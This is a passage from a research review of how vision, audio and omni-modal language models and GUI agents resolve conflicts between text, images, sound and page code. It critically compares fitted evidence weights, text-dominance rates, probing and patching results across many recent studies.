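Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, applied the same rule to four other VLMs and 2,000 questions about objects, colors and spatial relations. The text was a "retrieved document" that contradicted the picture, and in the text-only condition a plain gray image replaced the picture.

| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Integration bias |
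| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.32 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

On average, Qwen2-VL favored the image's answer in conflicts, even though it weighted the channels almost equally. This preference therefore seems to come mostly from stronger image evidence. Barua's study found the reverse pattern.

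All eight of these weights are below 1, as are those that Barua and colleagues fitted to individual items, so each source moves the log-odds less when the other is present than when it is alone. Measurement error could produce this. If a measured evidence strength of +6 is really +4 plus noise, the combined log-odds will reflect the +4, and a regression will make the model appear to underweight the evidence. Basavaraj and Chandel asked each question twice with the options swapped, then used the differences to estimate this noise and correct for it. In a noisy simulation with true weights of 0.7 and 1.6, ordinary regression gave 0.45 and 1.20, while the corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64.

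But in the real data, this kind of noise made up only 1 to 3% of the variation in measured evidence, so it can't account for weights as low as 0.59. Models may discount both sources when they contradict each other, as people do when cues disagree badly. Fitting the rule to agreeing inputs would test this directly, but neither study did so.

Basavaraj and Chandel also checked whether a model was biased toward particular answers. They paired items so that one had a picture of A and a document claiming B, and the other had a picture of B and a document claiming A. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text on both items in 41% of pairs, followed the image on both in 19%, and gave the same answer to both in the remaining 41%.

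They say that an ordinary conflict test would have counted all of those repeated answers as text-following, but it would have counted only half, because a model that answers A twice follows the image once and the document once. They also attribute the repeated answers to a prior preference for the concept, but differences between the pictures could have the same effect. If the picture of A is clear and the picture of B is not, a model with no such preference may answer A both times, following the image in one case and the text in the other.

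The additive model needs the probabilities of the answers, which aren't always available. Basavaraj and Chandel also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose interface didn't provide them. They found that Gemini followed the false document in 34% of conflicts, but couldn't determine whether the text was strong evidence or Gemini was biased toward text.

### The ruler experiment

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar used a task in which an answer can fall between the two sources, unlike the kettle question, where the color is either red or blue. Six VLMs estimated the position of a red marker on a line from 0 to 1. A picture showed the marker as a blob on a ruled line, at six levels of increasing width and noise. A sentence also gave the position, at six levels of precision ranging from an exact value to a range half as long as the line.

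The experimenters measured the model's error in 200 trials at each level, using only the picture or only the sentence. From these errors, they calculated how much weight an ideal observer would give the picture. They then ran 250 main trials for each of the 36 combinations, with the position that the sentence described up to 0.10 away from the picture's. The range in the sentence wasn't always centered on that position, so its midpoint could be further away. To find the weight that the model actually used, they regressed its answers on the picture's position and the range's midpoint.

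Comparing the actual weights with the ideal ones across the 36 combinations gives a slope. If the ideal weight on the picture rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the model's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the slope is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts as much as it should, and 0 means it doesn't adjust at all.

The result depends on how the ideal observer interprets "between 0.40 and 0.60". The usual formula treats the phrase as a bell curve centered on 0.50. Taken literally, the phrase rules out values outside the range and favors none inside it, so an observer with a clear picture of a marker at 0.45 has no reason to move its estimate toward 0.50. The table gives the slopes for both interpretations.

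| Model | Literal range | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models shifted weight toward the more reliable source, but under the literal reading of the sentence, they did so at only 11 to 82% of the ideal rate. The shift doesn't seem to require an instruction to combine the sources, since five of the models also ran without one and had slopes of 0.21 to 0.71.

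A slope close to 1 doesn't guarantee the right weights, since a model could adjust correctly but always give the picture too little weight. The average weight on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Without the ruler markings, the pictures were much harder to read, and five models nearly ignored them, with average weights of 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. By contrast, when the picture was sharp and the sentence was exact, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the picture a weight of 0.70.

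Four of the six models share a Qwen language model, and the other two read the ruler worst and had the lowest slopes, so the experiment covers less variety than six unrelated models would. Some conflicts were also less mild than they look, because in 39% of the conflict trials the picture's value lay outside the sentence's range. Accurate readings of both would have shown that one was wrong.

### Blending or switching

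Depending on the model, between 39 and 78% of the answers in the ruler experiment were exactly the midpoint of the sentence's range. An average weight hides this pattern. Suppose the picture shows 0.60 and the midpoint is 0.50. A model that blends them and answers 0.53 every time gets a picture weight of 0.3, and so does a model that answers 0.50 on 70% of trials and 0.60 on the rest. A plot of the individual answers would distinguish the two, with one peak for the first model and two for the second.

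Researchers have the same problem when they study people. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* added a switching probability to its model of each participant. This probability averaged about 0.2, so most participants were probably combining their senses. Children may not combine them. *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space* describes a task in which people returned objects to their places using visible landmarks and their sense of their own movement. Adults were more precise with both cues than with either alone. Children aged 4 and 8 were no more precise with both, and the best-fitting model assumed that they chose a single cue on each trial.

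The switching in the ruler experiment seems to conflict with Barua and colleagues' conclusion that VLMs blend evidence. One of their arguments is that a switching rule, which uses only the more confident channel, predicted the log-odds much worse than an additive rule, with an R² lower by 0.22 to 0.35. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the additive rule had two fitted weights and the switching rule had none. When both additive weights were fixed at 1, the switching rule's R² was only about 0.03 to 0.11 lower.

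One of their supplementary tests gives a better argument. They trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the combined log-odds from the same measurements. The forest could have learned a switching rule, such as "use the text unless the image is twice as strong". With training examples from the whole grid, it beat the additive rule by at most 0.015 in R². If the models' log-odds had followed such a rule, the forest should have done much better.

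The two results are compatible because a model can blend the evidence for each possible answer and still give an answer that comes entirely from one source. Here are invented scores for three answers to the ruler question, with higher scores meaning more support.

| Answer | Support from sentence | Support from picture | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

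The model adds the support from both sources for every answer, but 0.50 has the highest total, so the model appears to copy the sentence. If a vaguer sentence gave 0.50 a support of only 2, its total would fall to 3, and the answer would change to 0.60. The compromise never has the highest total because the sentence gives it no support. People's impressions of size or position spread support more gradually across nearby values, so values between the two cues get some support from both. Xie and Alanwar analyzed the models' answers in this task but not the probabilities behind them, so it isn't known whether the models did this.

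### Shifts in the right direction

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had earlier tested nine models on similar tasks, such as locating a marker, comparing two lines, and judging the distance between the ends of a maze path. The text versions of the marker and line tasks were drawings made of typed characters.

The team tested whether each model's behavior changes in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts. An observer who gets a noisier picture should rely more on a prior, which is what earlier trials suggest about typical values. The team fitted the weight each model puts on this prior, then made five changes that should increase it: two kinds of blur, a longer history of trials, a statement of the range of recent values, and a prompt about noise. For each change, a model gets +1 if the weight rises or stays the same, −1 if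 it falls, and 0 if the model has practically stopped using the current input. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

All nine models had positive totals, from about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to about 12 for GPT-5 Mini. The score is lenient because it ignores the size of the change and counts no change as a success. The prompt about noise also tells the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a shift in that condition may show only that the model follows instructions.

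A model can have a high total and still combine sources poorly. On the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 0.01 with the text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, relative to the error from always guessing the middle of the range. Under the reliability rule, the image should get less than 1% of the weight, but it noticeably affected the answers. Llama-4 Maverick had the opposite result. Given both sources, it made smaller errors than the best weighted average of its single-source answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines the sources nonlinearly. It may also read one source better when the other is present, which single-channel baselines can't show.

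### Relative uncertainty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, separate evidence from bias with a different measure, entropy. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over many. If Hₜ is the entropy of the model's answer from the text alone and Hᵥ the entropy from the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

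ΔH = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

It ranges from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain about the text. For example, it is −1 when Hₜ = 0.2 and Hᵥ = 0.6.

The team asked models for the color of a shape in a drawing and varied the two entropies separately. They made the drawing harder by shrinking the shape and adding up to 70 others, some partly covering it. They made the text harder by requiring more inference, from "The square is blue" to a statement that the square has the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models they tested followed the text steadily less often as its relative uncertainty rose.

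The curves of different models cross 50% at different places. Zhang and colleagues call this crossing the balance point and treat it as the model's inherent preference. A model with a balance point of −1 has to be much more certain about the text to follow it even half the time, so it prefers images. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but Qwen2.5-VL's balance point was further toward images. Qwen2-VL's rate was higher because more of the images were easy for it, so ranking the two models by following rate would have put their preferences in the wrong order.

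The balance point has much the same role as the integration bias, but entropy is a rougher measure of evidence than the log-odds between the two competing answers, because it doesn't show which answers are likely. If a model splits its probability between red and orange when it sees the kettle, its entropy is high, though it may give blue almost no probability. In a conflict between red and blue, the image would then be strong evidence for red, which the log-odds would reflect.

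"Inherent" also seems too strong, because the balance points moved considerably from one dataset to another. The integration bias varies too; for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) calls modality preference "an artifact of the evaluation setup", because its direction changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the composition of the evidence.

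The additive model predicts some of those changes, because a new dataset brings stronger or weaker evidence, which can change which input the model follows even if the weights stay the same. The effect of order is harder to explain this way, since moving an image to the end of the prompt doesn't change what it shows. Either the weights depend on the prompt's layout or the rule is missing a term for position. Until someone measures this, a fitted integration bias describes a model only on one kind of material with one prompt format. Within those limits, it is more informative than a following rate, because it held up when the researchers damaged the inputs in new ways.

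## Speech and sound against text and image

A transcript of someone saying "Closed stations are shown in normal font" keeps the words but not the voice, so it can replace the recording for any question about the words. This gives speech experiments a control that experiments with photographs lack. If a model follows a false transcript over a recording, the experimenter can replace the recording with an accurate transcript and retest. If the model still follows the false text, it has trouble with the instructions about which source to trust. If it now follows the accurate text, the trouble involves the sound.

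### Speech against a false transcript

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, ran this control in a study of 57,602 conflicts in eight languages. Each conflict paired a real recording with a transcript that differed in one element, such as a number, adjective, time or negation. A question about that element had two options, one matching the recording and one matching the transcript. Billa used a prompt saying that the transcript might be incorrect and that the model should answer from what it heard, so the option matching the recording was correct.

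The score is the text-dominance ratio:

TDR = followed text / (followed text + followed audio)

This is the share of valid replies that followed the text. For the control, the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed the recordings, and two of the models received both its transcript and the false transcript, with the same warnings about reliability.

| Model | Correct from audio alone | Follows false text over audio | Follows false text over true text |
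| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 82% | 48.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 78% | 63.2% | not tested |

All four models are old, so the gap between the last two columns matters more than the exact percentages. The control is slightly easier because it leaves out the 7% of items where Whisper misheard the key word. But even if Gemini had followed the false text on all of those items, it would still have followed the false text on 10.6% of the remaining items.

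Billa concludes that the models understand speech well enough but can't weigh it properly against text. The control shows that the sound matters, but accuracy is too crude to show that speech is as strong evidence for the models as text. Gemini was about equally accurate from English and Chinese recordings alone (98 and 96%), yet it followed the false text 8% of the time in English and 32% in Chinese. Gemini may get weaker evidence from Chinese speech or give that speech less weight. Comparing the log-odds from the recording alone with those from the transcript alone would help distinguish these explanations.

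### Changing the prompt and the model

Billa also varied the prompt on 14,369 English and Japanese items. With the usual warning, Gemini followed the false transcript 19% of the time. Telling it to ignore the transcript completely lowered this to 7.9%, and saying that the transcript was "deliberately corrupted" lowered it to 3.8%. Telling Gemini to transcribe the recording first and answer from its own transcription raised the rate to 33%.

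According to Billa, distrusting the text helps, while transcribing makes the model rely on text even more. Both results have simpler possible explanations. With only two options, a model told that the transcript is corrupt can pick the option that isn't in it, without using the audio. Adding a third option that matched neither source would reveal this. The transcription prompt dropped one of the two warnings about the transcript. The general instructions also required a fixed reply format that began with the answer. If they applied here too, Gemini could not write a transcription before answering.

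Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox on a mixture of conflicting and agreeing items, training only the adapter in one run and only the language model in the other. The adapter is the layer that converts the audio encoder's output into input for the language model. The test items had kinds of changes that the training data did not include.

| Ultravox | Follows false text | Correct from audio alone | Correct when both agree |
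| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Adapter trained | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Billa attributes text-following to the language model rather than the audio side, because only the second run reduced it. The results in the second column make this doubtful. After the adapter training, Ultravox did little better than guessing between two options when given only audio, so it may have followed the text because it had nothing else to use. Neither run changed the audio encoder.

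In the other run, the model followed the recording in three quarters of conflicts but could barely answer from recordings alone. It may have learned to choose against the transcript whenever the prompt contains a warning about it, since Billa's templates include that warning only when the item contains a conflict. However, text-following fell to 7.6% in English but stayed at 49 to 54% in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, which counts against this explanation because the same shortcut should have been available in those languages. The low score on audio alone may also be partly due to the format, since the training mixture had no audio-only items. The runs show that training the language model can change which source it follows, but they don't establish why it followed text in the first place.

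### Taking the false text away

In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the recording and removed only the conflicting text. In one item, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, the text says the sound is not constant, and the question is whether the sound is constant. The team calculated the log-odds of the recording's answer against the text's answer, once with the recording alone and once with both. They counted a flip when the model favored the recording's answer with the recording alone but the text's answer when the text was added.

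Averaged over five models and four tasks, 64.1% of conflicts produced a flip.

| Task | Correct, agreeing text | Correct, no text | Correct, conflicting text | Flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about sounds | 99% | 85% | 18% | 69% |
| Vocal sounds, such as a cough | 97% | 76% | 14% | 73% |
| Emotion in speech | 98% | 49% | 5% | 57% |
| Content of speech | 97% | 97% | 34% | 58% |

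The emotion task has more flips than correct answers without text because a flip compares only two of the seven emotions. A model can rank "fearful" above the text's "sad" and still answer "angry".

The flips rule out a failure to perceive the audio as the explanation for most of these errors. Gao and colleagues call these errors failures of arbitration, but a model that weighted both sources correctly would also flip whenever the text was stronger evidence. Nothing in the example prompt indicates that the description is unreliable, so following it isn't clearly a failure.

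The team then looked for where in the network the answer changes, using activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. They used conflicts that the model answered correctly without the text and incorrectly with it. Copying activity from the run without text into the run with text restored the recording's answer in 81% of cases when done at the last position before the answer, and the effect was concentrated in the middle to late layers. Copying activity at the positions of the recording or the question never restored it.

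In Gao and colleagues' example prompt, the recording comes before the text, and in networks of this kind a token can draw only on earlier ones. The activity at the recording's positions would therefore have been the same in both runs, so copying it could not have changed anything. The zero at those positions thus doesn't support their conclusion that perception isn't the problem. Copying did succeed at the last position, but late activity there largely determines the answer, so this result shows by which point the text has determined the answer, but not why it does.

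The team also used the comparison to correct the model's answers. When the answers with and without text differ, and the model is confident about the recording, their rule moves the scores toward those from the recording alone. The same rule, applied to images instead of recordings, raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on conflicts from 43% to 83.5%. It works only if the user already knows which source the model should follow.

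### Is the sound suppressed or outweighed?

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) identified which parts of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox matter most for answering from text and which matter most for answering from speech. They then replaced the first group's activity at the text positions with its average. When text and speech conflicted over an adjective, this raised the share of answers matching the speech from 33% to 82% in Qwen2-Audio and from 37% to 92% in Ultravox.

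The network had clearly retained the speech information. Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that the text pathway "actively suppresses" it. But silencing the parts that process the text is close to deleting the text, so the model would then act on the speech even if the text had only outweighed it before.

They also tried to strengthen the speech by back-patching, which copies its late-layer activity into earlier layers. This raised speech-following in Qwen2-Audio from 30 to 46% on average over eight languages, and by 10 points in English. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, repeated the test on 300 English items with new synthetic voices, and speech-following barely changed, from 20.7 to 21.3%. The confidence interval for this change, −2.7 to +4.0 points, excludes the original English gain. They suspect that the best choice of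 layers depends on the particular recordings, in which case the method is too fragile to reveal much about how models handle conflict in general.

### The voice against the words

An ordinary transcript can't answer questions about the voice itself, such as whether the speaker sounds angry. Banerjee and colleagues made 3,594 items from acted speech, including conflicts in which the text gave the wrong emotion or gender for the speaker. The models followed the text in 78% of conflicts on average. The rate was lower for sarcasm, at 21 to 65% depending on the model.

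The single-channel baselines show that models can follow the text at similar rates for different reasons. In emotion conflicts, Qwen2-Audio followed the text 98.7% of the time and Phi-4-multimodal 93.1%. From the voice alone, Qwen2-Audio named the right emotion 54% of the time and Phi-4-multimodal 13.5%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Phi-4-multimodal still passed the team's screening, which required only a score above chance. Because it could barely recognize emotion from the voice, its 93.1% is almost no evidence of how it weighs voices against text.

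Qwen2-Audio also followed the text in 95% of cases where the text and audio disagreed about the speaker's gender. It did so even though the input to its language model contained the correct gender, which a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) recovered with 100% accuracy.

To trace how the false claim affected the output, the team prevented some positions in the network from reading it. Blocking only the position that produces a multiple-choice answer changed almost nothing. When Qwen2-Audio wrote free descriptions, the team blocked every generated word from reading the claim in the middle layers. The share of descriptions naming the false emotion fell from 100% to 38%, and the share naming the false gender fell from 100% to 43%. Accuracy rose on items where the claim matched the audio, so the blocking had not simply damaged the model. These tests used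 only about 30 items each.

Banerjee and colleagues infer that the network copies the claim into the tokens after it, so the claim can reach the answer through those tokens. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that cleaning up the question's positions didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues closed the direct route from the claim to the answer and left the indirect one open, while Gao and colleagues did roughly the reverse.

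The paper also says that the repair works only in free-form answers, so multiple-choice benchmarks may miss it. But in a multiple-choice test from the same paper that blocked every position after the claim, text-following on emotion fell from 98% to 15%. Accuracy on agreeing items also fell, from 100% to 37%. The choice of positions seems to matter at least as much as the answer format.

### Finding where a sound comes from

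A sound can conflict with a picture in location as well as content. In *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared models with 15 people, who wore stereo headphones and clicked where in a picture a sound seemed to come from. The experiment had six conditions, illustrated here with a barking dog.

| Condition | Picture | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | A dog | Bark from the dog |
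| Conflict | A silent dog and a cat | Bark from the cat |
| No matching object | A cat but no dog | Bark from the cat |
| Sound alone | Plain gray or visual noise | Bark from a random place |
| Picture alone | A dog | Silence or noise |
| Several candidates | Two to five dogs | Bark from one of them |

People were less accurate when the sound and picture conflicted, but they stayed above chance, and they could also locate sounds when the picture was no help. IS3, one of the strongest models, fell to near chance in the conflict condition and to chance with sound alone. Jia and colleagues then fine-tuned IS3 on pictures paired with simulated stereo sound. This version did better in the conflict condition but was still at chance with sound alone.

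The team describes this as a bias toward vision. The bias comes partly from how the models work. IS3 compares the sound with each region of the picture and chooses the most similar one, so it picks out things that resemble a bark's usual source and has nothing to match in a gray picture. Many models were also trained on mono recordings, which lack the differences between the two ears that people use to tell left from right.

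The problem is clearest in the condition with several candidates. For medium-sized objects, people clicked on an animal or object of the right kind 99% of the time and on the one making the sound 64% of the time. The fine-tuned model scored 90% and 14%. When it found the right kind of object, it chose the one making the sound about 16% of the time, which is worse than picking at random among two to five. It had learned to use sound to identify the kind of object, but hardly at all to locate the source.

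In the published version of the study, Jia and colleagues replace the fine-tuned model with EchoPin, which receives stereo sound filtered to imitate the effects of the head and outer ears. EchoPin outperforms the existing models and, like people, locates sounds more precisely from left to right than up and down.

### What a third channel adds

Omni-modal models take text, images and sound together, so all three can disagree. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on 1,000 items in which a picture, a recording and a sentence each supported a different option. Eight models chose the picture's option more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 72% of items and chose the text's option on only 7%. Every model chose the sound's option on fewer than 21% of items. When two inputs conflicted, every model favored the picture over text or sound, and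 text over sound.

The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text on 52% of the three-way items, even though both had favored the picture when only the picture and the text were present. Adding a sound that they mostly ignored reversed their preference between picture and text. A simple additive rule doesn't predict this, because evidence for a third answer should have little bearing on which of the first two is right. A ranking of channels from two-way tests may therefore not hold when a model has more inputs.

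The form of the evidence also matters. A photo of a dog differs in form from the written words "this is a dog", and earlier tests mostly used photos for the image and sentences for the text. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen et al., 2026) separated channel from form by using either a photo or a printed sentence as the image, and either a real recording or a spoken sentence as the audio. It included all four combinations for each of 2,000 three-way conflicts and used open-ended questions.

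The image was still the most common single source in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition, but its lead depended on the form of the inputs. With spoken sentences as the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photos 50% of the time and printed sentences 13%. For audio, verbal input had more influence than nonverbal input. When the image was a photo, Gemma 4 followed spoken sentences 25% of the time and real recordings 0.9%. Piao and colleagues suggest this is because image encoders learn mainly from photos, while many audio encoders are first trained for speech recognition. Other studies may therefore have found low scores for sound partly because they used barks and engines instead of speech.

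A model can follow a sentence printed in an image over a conflicting sentence given as text. For Gemma 4, this is largely an effect of input order rather than a pure preference for images. When all three sources were sentences, Gemma 4 followed the image 76% of the time if it came first and 17% if it came second.

Open-ended questions also let a model decline to choose. When all three sources were sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni pointed out the conflict, or listed all three claims without choosing, in 60% of its answers. The other four models did so in 1.5 to 14% of theirs. Piao and colleagues count this as the right response, since nothing in the items makes one source more reliable. The multiple-choice test by Yan and colleagues has no such option, so its rates describe forced choices.

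Both teams also trained probes to predict which channel a model would follow, but they reached different conclusions. Yan and colleagues say that the preference is absent in early layers and emerges in the middle to late ones, while Piao and colleagues could mostly detect it within the first two layers. Their results differ less than these conclusions suggest. For Qwen2.5-Omni, which both teams tested, Yan and colleagues' early probes were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common channels. The early layers therefore already held some information about the eventual choice, and it became much clearer in later layers.

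A third channel can also settle a conflict between two others by supporting one of them. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning with video, audio, images and text. The benchmark includes conflicts that have a correct resolution, so pointing out the disagreement isn't enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73% of all the questions correctly, compared with 89% for people. Across ten models, 86 to 95% of failures came from following one channel and ignoring the others.

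The dominant channel depended on the task. In one type of item, a voice confidently gives the wrong cause for an event whose real cause is visible in the video. The ten models averaged 5.5% on these items. In another type, audio and video also conflict, but the item includes an image that can resolve the conflict and an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the ruler shown is only illustrative. The models averaged 61.6% on these.

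Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this difference of 56 points to both the disclaimer and the tie-breaking image, but the comparison can't separate their effects. In their broader results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on conflicts rose from 65% with video and audio to 86% when there was also an image, and Qwen3-Omni's rose from 37% to 78%. The tasks with an image were different from those without one, however, so the image may not explain these increases. Removing the image from the same items, or making it support the wrong side, would show whether the models were using it to break the tie.

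## Software agents: the screen against the page's code

The software that runs a GUI agent may copy a page's code and take the screenshot at slightly different moments. If a stock price changes from 101.20 to 101.35 in between, the agent receives two prices for the same stock. Any clock, counter or live price can cause this kind of conflict without anyone tampering with the page.

Other differences last longer. A button's code may include a tooltip or a screen-reader description that doesn't match the visible text. The code may also list elements that the screen doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues cite a dataset of Android screens in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, the study that provided the "Reservations" and "Budget Truck" example. People checked the code of those screens and found that 10.6% of the listed elements had no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of the screens had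 at least one such element.

Zhang and colleagues collected 735 test items from websites, phone apps and desktop programs to measure how often agents copy their answers from the code.

### The test items

Each item has a real screenshot, the matching code, and a question about one element with two possible answers.

| Items | Number | On the screen | In the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 120 | A label such as "Reservations" | Another string from the same page |
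| Phone controls | 50 | An icon, image or switch | A text label |
| Desktop buttons | 60 | An icon or a text label | The opposite type |
| Live web pages | 225 | The current text | Different text, with no edit |
| Ghost elements | 250 | Possibly nothing | An element |
| Visible phone controls | 30 | An element | The same element |

The team edited the code for the web text, phone controls and desktop buttons, but left the live pages and ghost elements unchanged. Four open-weight models answered all the items, and three OpenAI models answered the 310 items in the original version of the test.

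To check whether the edited conflicts were more extreme than those an agent meets in practice, the team compared edited and natural pairs of web strings on five measures, such as how many characters differ and how many words the two strings share. On each measure, 93 to 100% of the edited pairs fell within the range that covers the middle 90% of natural pairs.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

The Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG) counts only the items that a model reads correctly from the screenshot alone, and gives the share of them on which the model follows conflicting code:

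PFG = (read correctly from the screenshot alone, but follows the code in conflict) / (read correctly from the screenshot alone)

For example, GPT-5.4 answered 111 of the 120 web-text items correctly from the screenshot. In the conflict condition, it followed the code on 57 of those 111 items and on all nine that it had misread, for a total of 66. Its gap is 57/111, or 0.51.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Follows code in conflict | PFG |
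| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 61% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 |

A preference for particular strings doesn't explain these results. When the team drew the other string on the screen and left the code unchanged, GPT-5.4 followed the screen on 35% of items, compared with 45% in the original direction. InternVL3-8B followed the screen on 13% of items, compared with 21% in the original direction.

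Some of the correct readings are probably lucky guesses, because each question has only two options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would score 86% from the screenshot if it read 72% of the items and guessed the rest. In the worst case, it followed the code on every item it guessed correctly, and its gap on the items it could read would be 0.16 instead of 0.30. The team also showed the open models a tight crop around the element, which raised accuracy to 91 to 93%, so fewer of the correct answers could be guesses. Among the items that Qwen2.5-VL-7B read correctly from the crop, the gap was 0.34, and the same worst-case correction lowers it only to 0.29. But a crop is easier to read than a whole page, so the safest subset would be the items that a model reads correctly from both.

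Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models process the right value and then override it. That describes the outcome but doesn't establish its cause. As with Qwen3 and the blurred images, the gap doesn't show whether the models give the screen too little weight or just get weaker evidence from it than from the code. The team's gradient measurements suggest that the image still had some influence, which fits either explanation.

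People followed the conflicting code only 3% of the time, but their task was to pick the value on the screen, while the models' usual prompt didn't specify which source to trust. When the prompt stated that the screenshot was authoritative, GPT-5.4 followed the code on 10% of web-text items, compared with 5% for people. With similar instructions, then, most of the difference between GPT-5.4 and people disappears.

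### Changing the prompt and deleting the value

The team tried several versions of the prompt on GPT-5.4.

| Prompt for the web-text items | Follows the code |
| --- | --- |
| Usual prompt | 55% |
| Screenshot placed first | 24% |
| Warning that the code may be out of date | 8% |
| Screenshot described as authoritative | 10% |
| Conflicting value deleted from the code | 14% |
| Screenshot withheld | 94% |

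Placing the screenshot first more than halved the rate. Li and colleagues had found that three other VLMs followed the image more when it came last, so the direction of the order effect varies.

Deleting the conflicting value but keeping the surrounding code lowered the rate from 55% to 14%, not far above the 7% of items that GPT-5.4 got wrong with the screenshot alone. Removing other parts of the code or changing its format changed the rate by at most three points. The conflicting value itself, rather than the presence of code, therefore seems to cause most of the effect.

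To remove the conflicting string from the open models' input, the team set the numbers that represent it to zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this switched 63% of the code-following answers back to the screen's value, while zeroing the same number of random tokens in the code switched 3%. The figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas-7B, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B.

The team says this traces the effect to a single copied value. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OS-Atlas-7B fairly well, but 70% of InternVL3-8B's answers stayed the same after the value was removed, even though the model could read 89% of the screens. Either something else in the code also pointed to that answer, or tokens made of zeros are so unusual that they disrupt the model in other ways.

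### Icons are different

On the phone items, the screen showed an icon, image or switch, but the code described it as a text label. Five of the seven models followed the screen on 80 to 98% of these items. GPT-4o followed it on 98% of them but on only 28% of the web-text items. A general tendency to follow the code would have lowered both figures. One possible explanation is that the screen provides stronger evidence on the phone items, because an icon is easy to distinguish from text.

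GPT-5.4 nano and OS-Atlas-7B followed the screen on only about 40% of the phone items. OS-Atlas is a specialized GUI agent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it relies on lists of elements because it was trained to act on them. This is plausible, but they didn't test the same model before that training.

Results for desktop buttons varied more, partly because many buttons show both an icon and text, which makes the correct answer unclear. On the 46 items whose answers two annotators confirmed, GPT-4o followed the code 4% of the time and OS-Atlas-7B followed it 98% of the time.

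### Conflicts on live pages

For the live pages, a crawler visited 38 websites and looked for elements whose code did not match the screen. It saved the code, waited a fixed time, and then took the screenshot, to catch values that change. After an audit, 182 items remained. The table shows how often the open models followed the code.

| Model | Screen-reader description | Tooltip | Outdated value |
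| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 3% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2% | 1% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% | 88% |

The models almost never confused a tooltip or description with the visible text. They followed the code much more often when it contained an old value of the same field, such as a price from a few seconds earlier. Unlike most button descriptions, an old price is a believable answer to the question.

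The outdated values are the best evidence that the effect occurs without edits, but there are only 42 of them, from 11 sites. The crawler also waited on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often working agents encounter such values.

Two people checked all 250 candidate ghost elements and agreed that 114 were absent from the screen. With the code present, InternVL3-8B reported 94% of these as visible. It had detected 77% of the absences from the screenshot alone, but it reversed its answer on 93% of those when the code was added. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99% as visible with the code, but it had detected only 45% of the absences from the screenshot alone, which is no better than guessing, so we can infer little from its result about how it combines the screenshot and the code.

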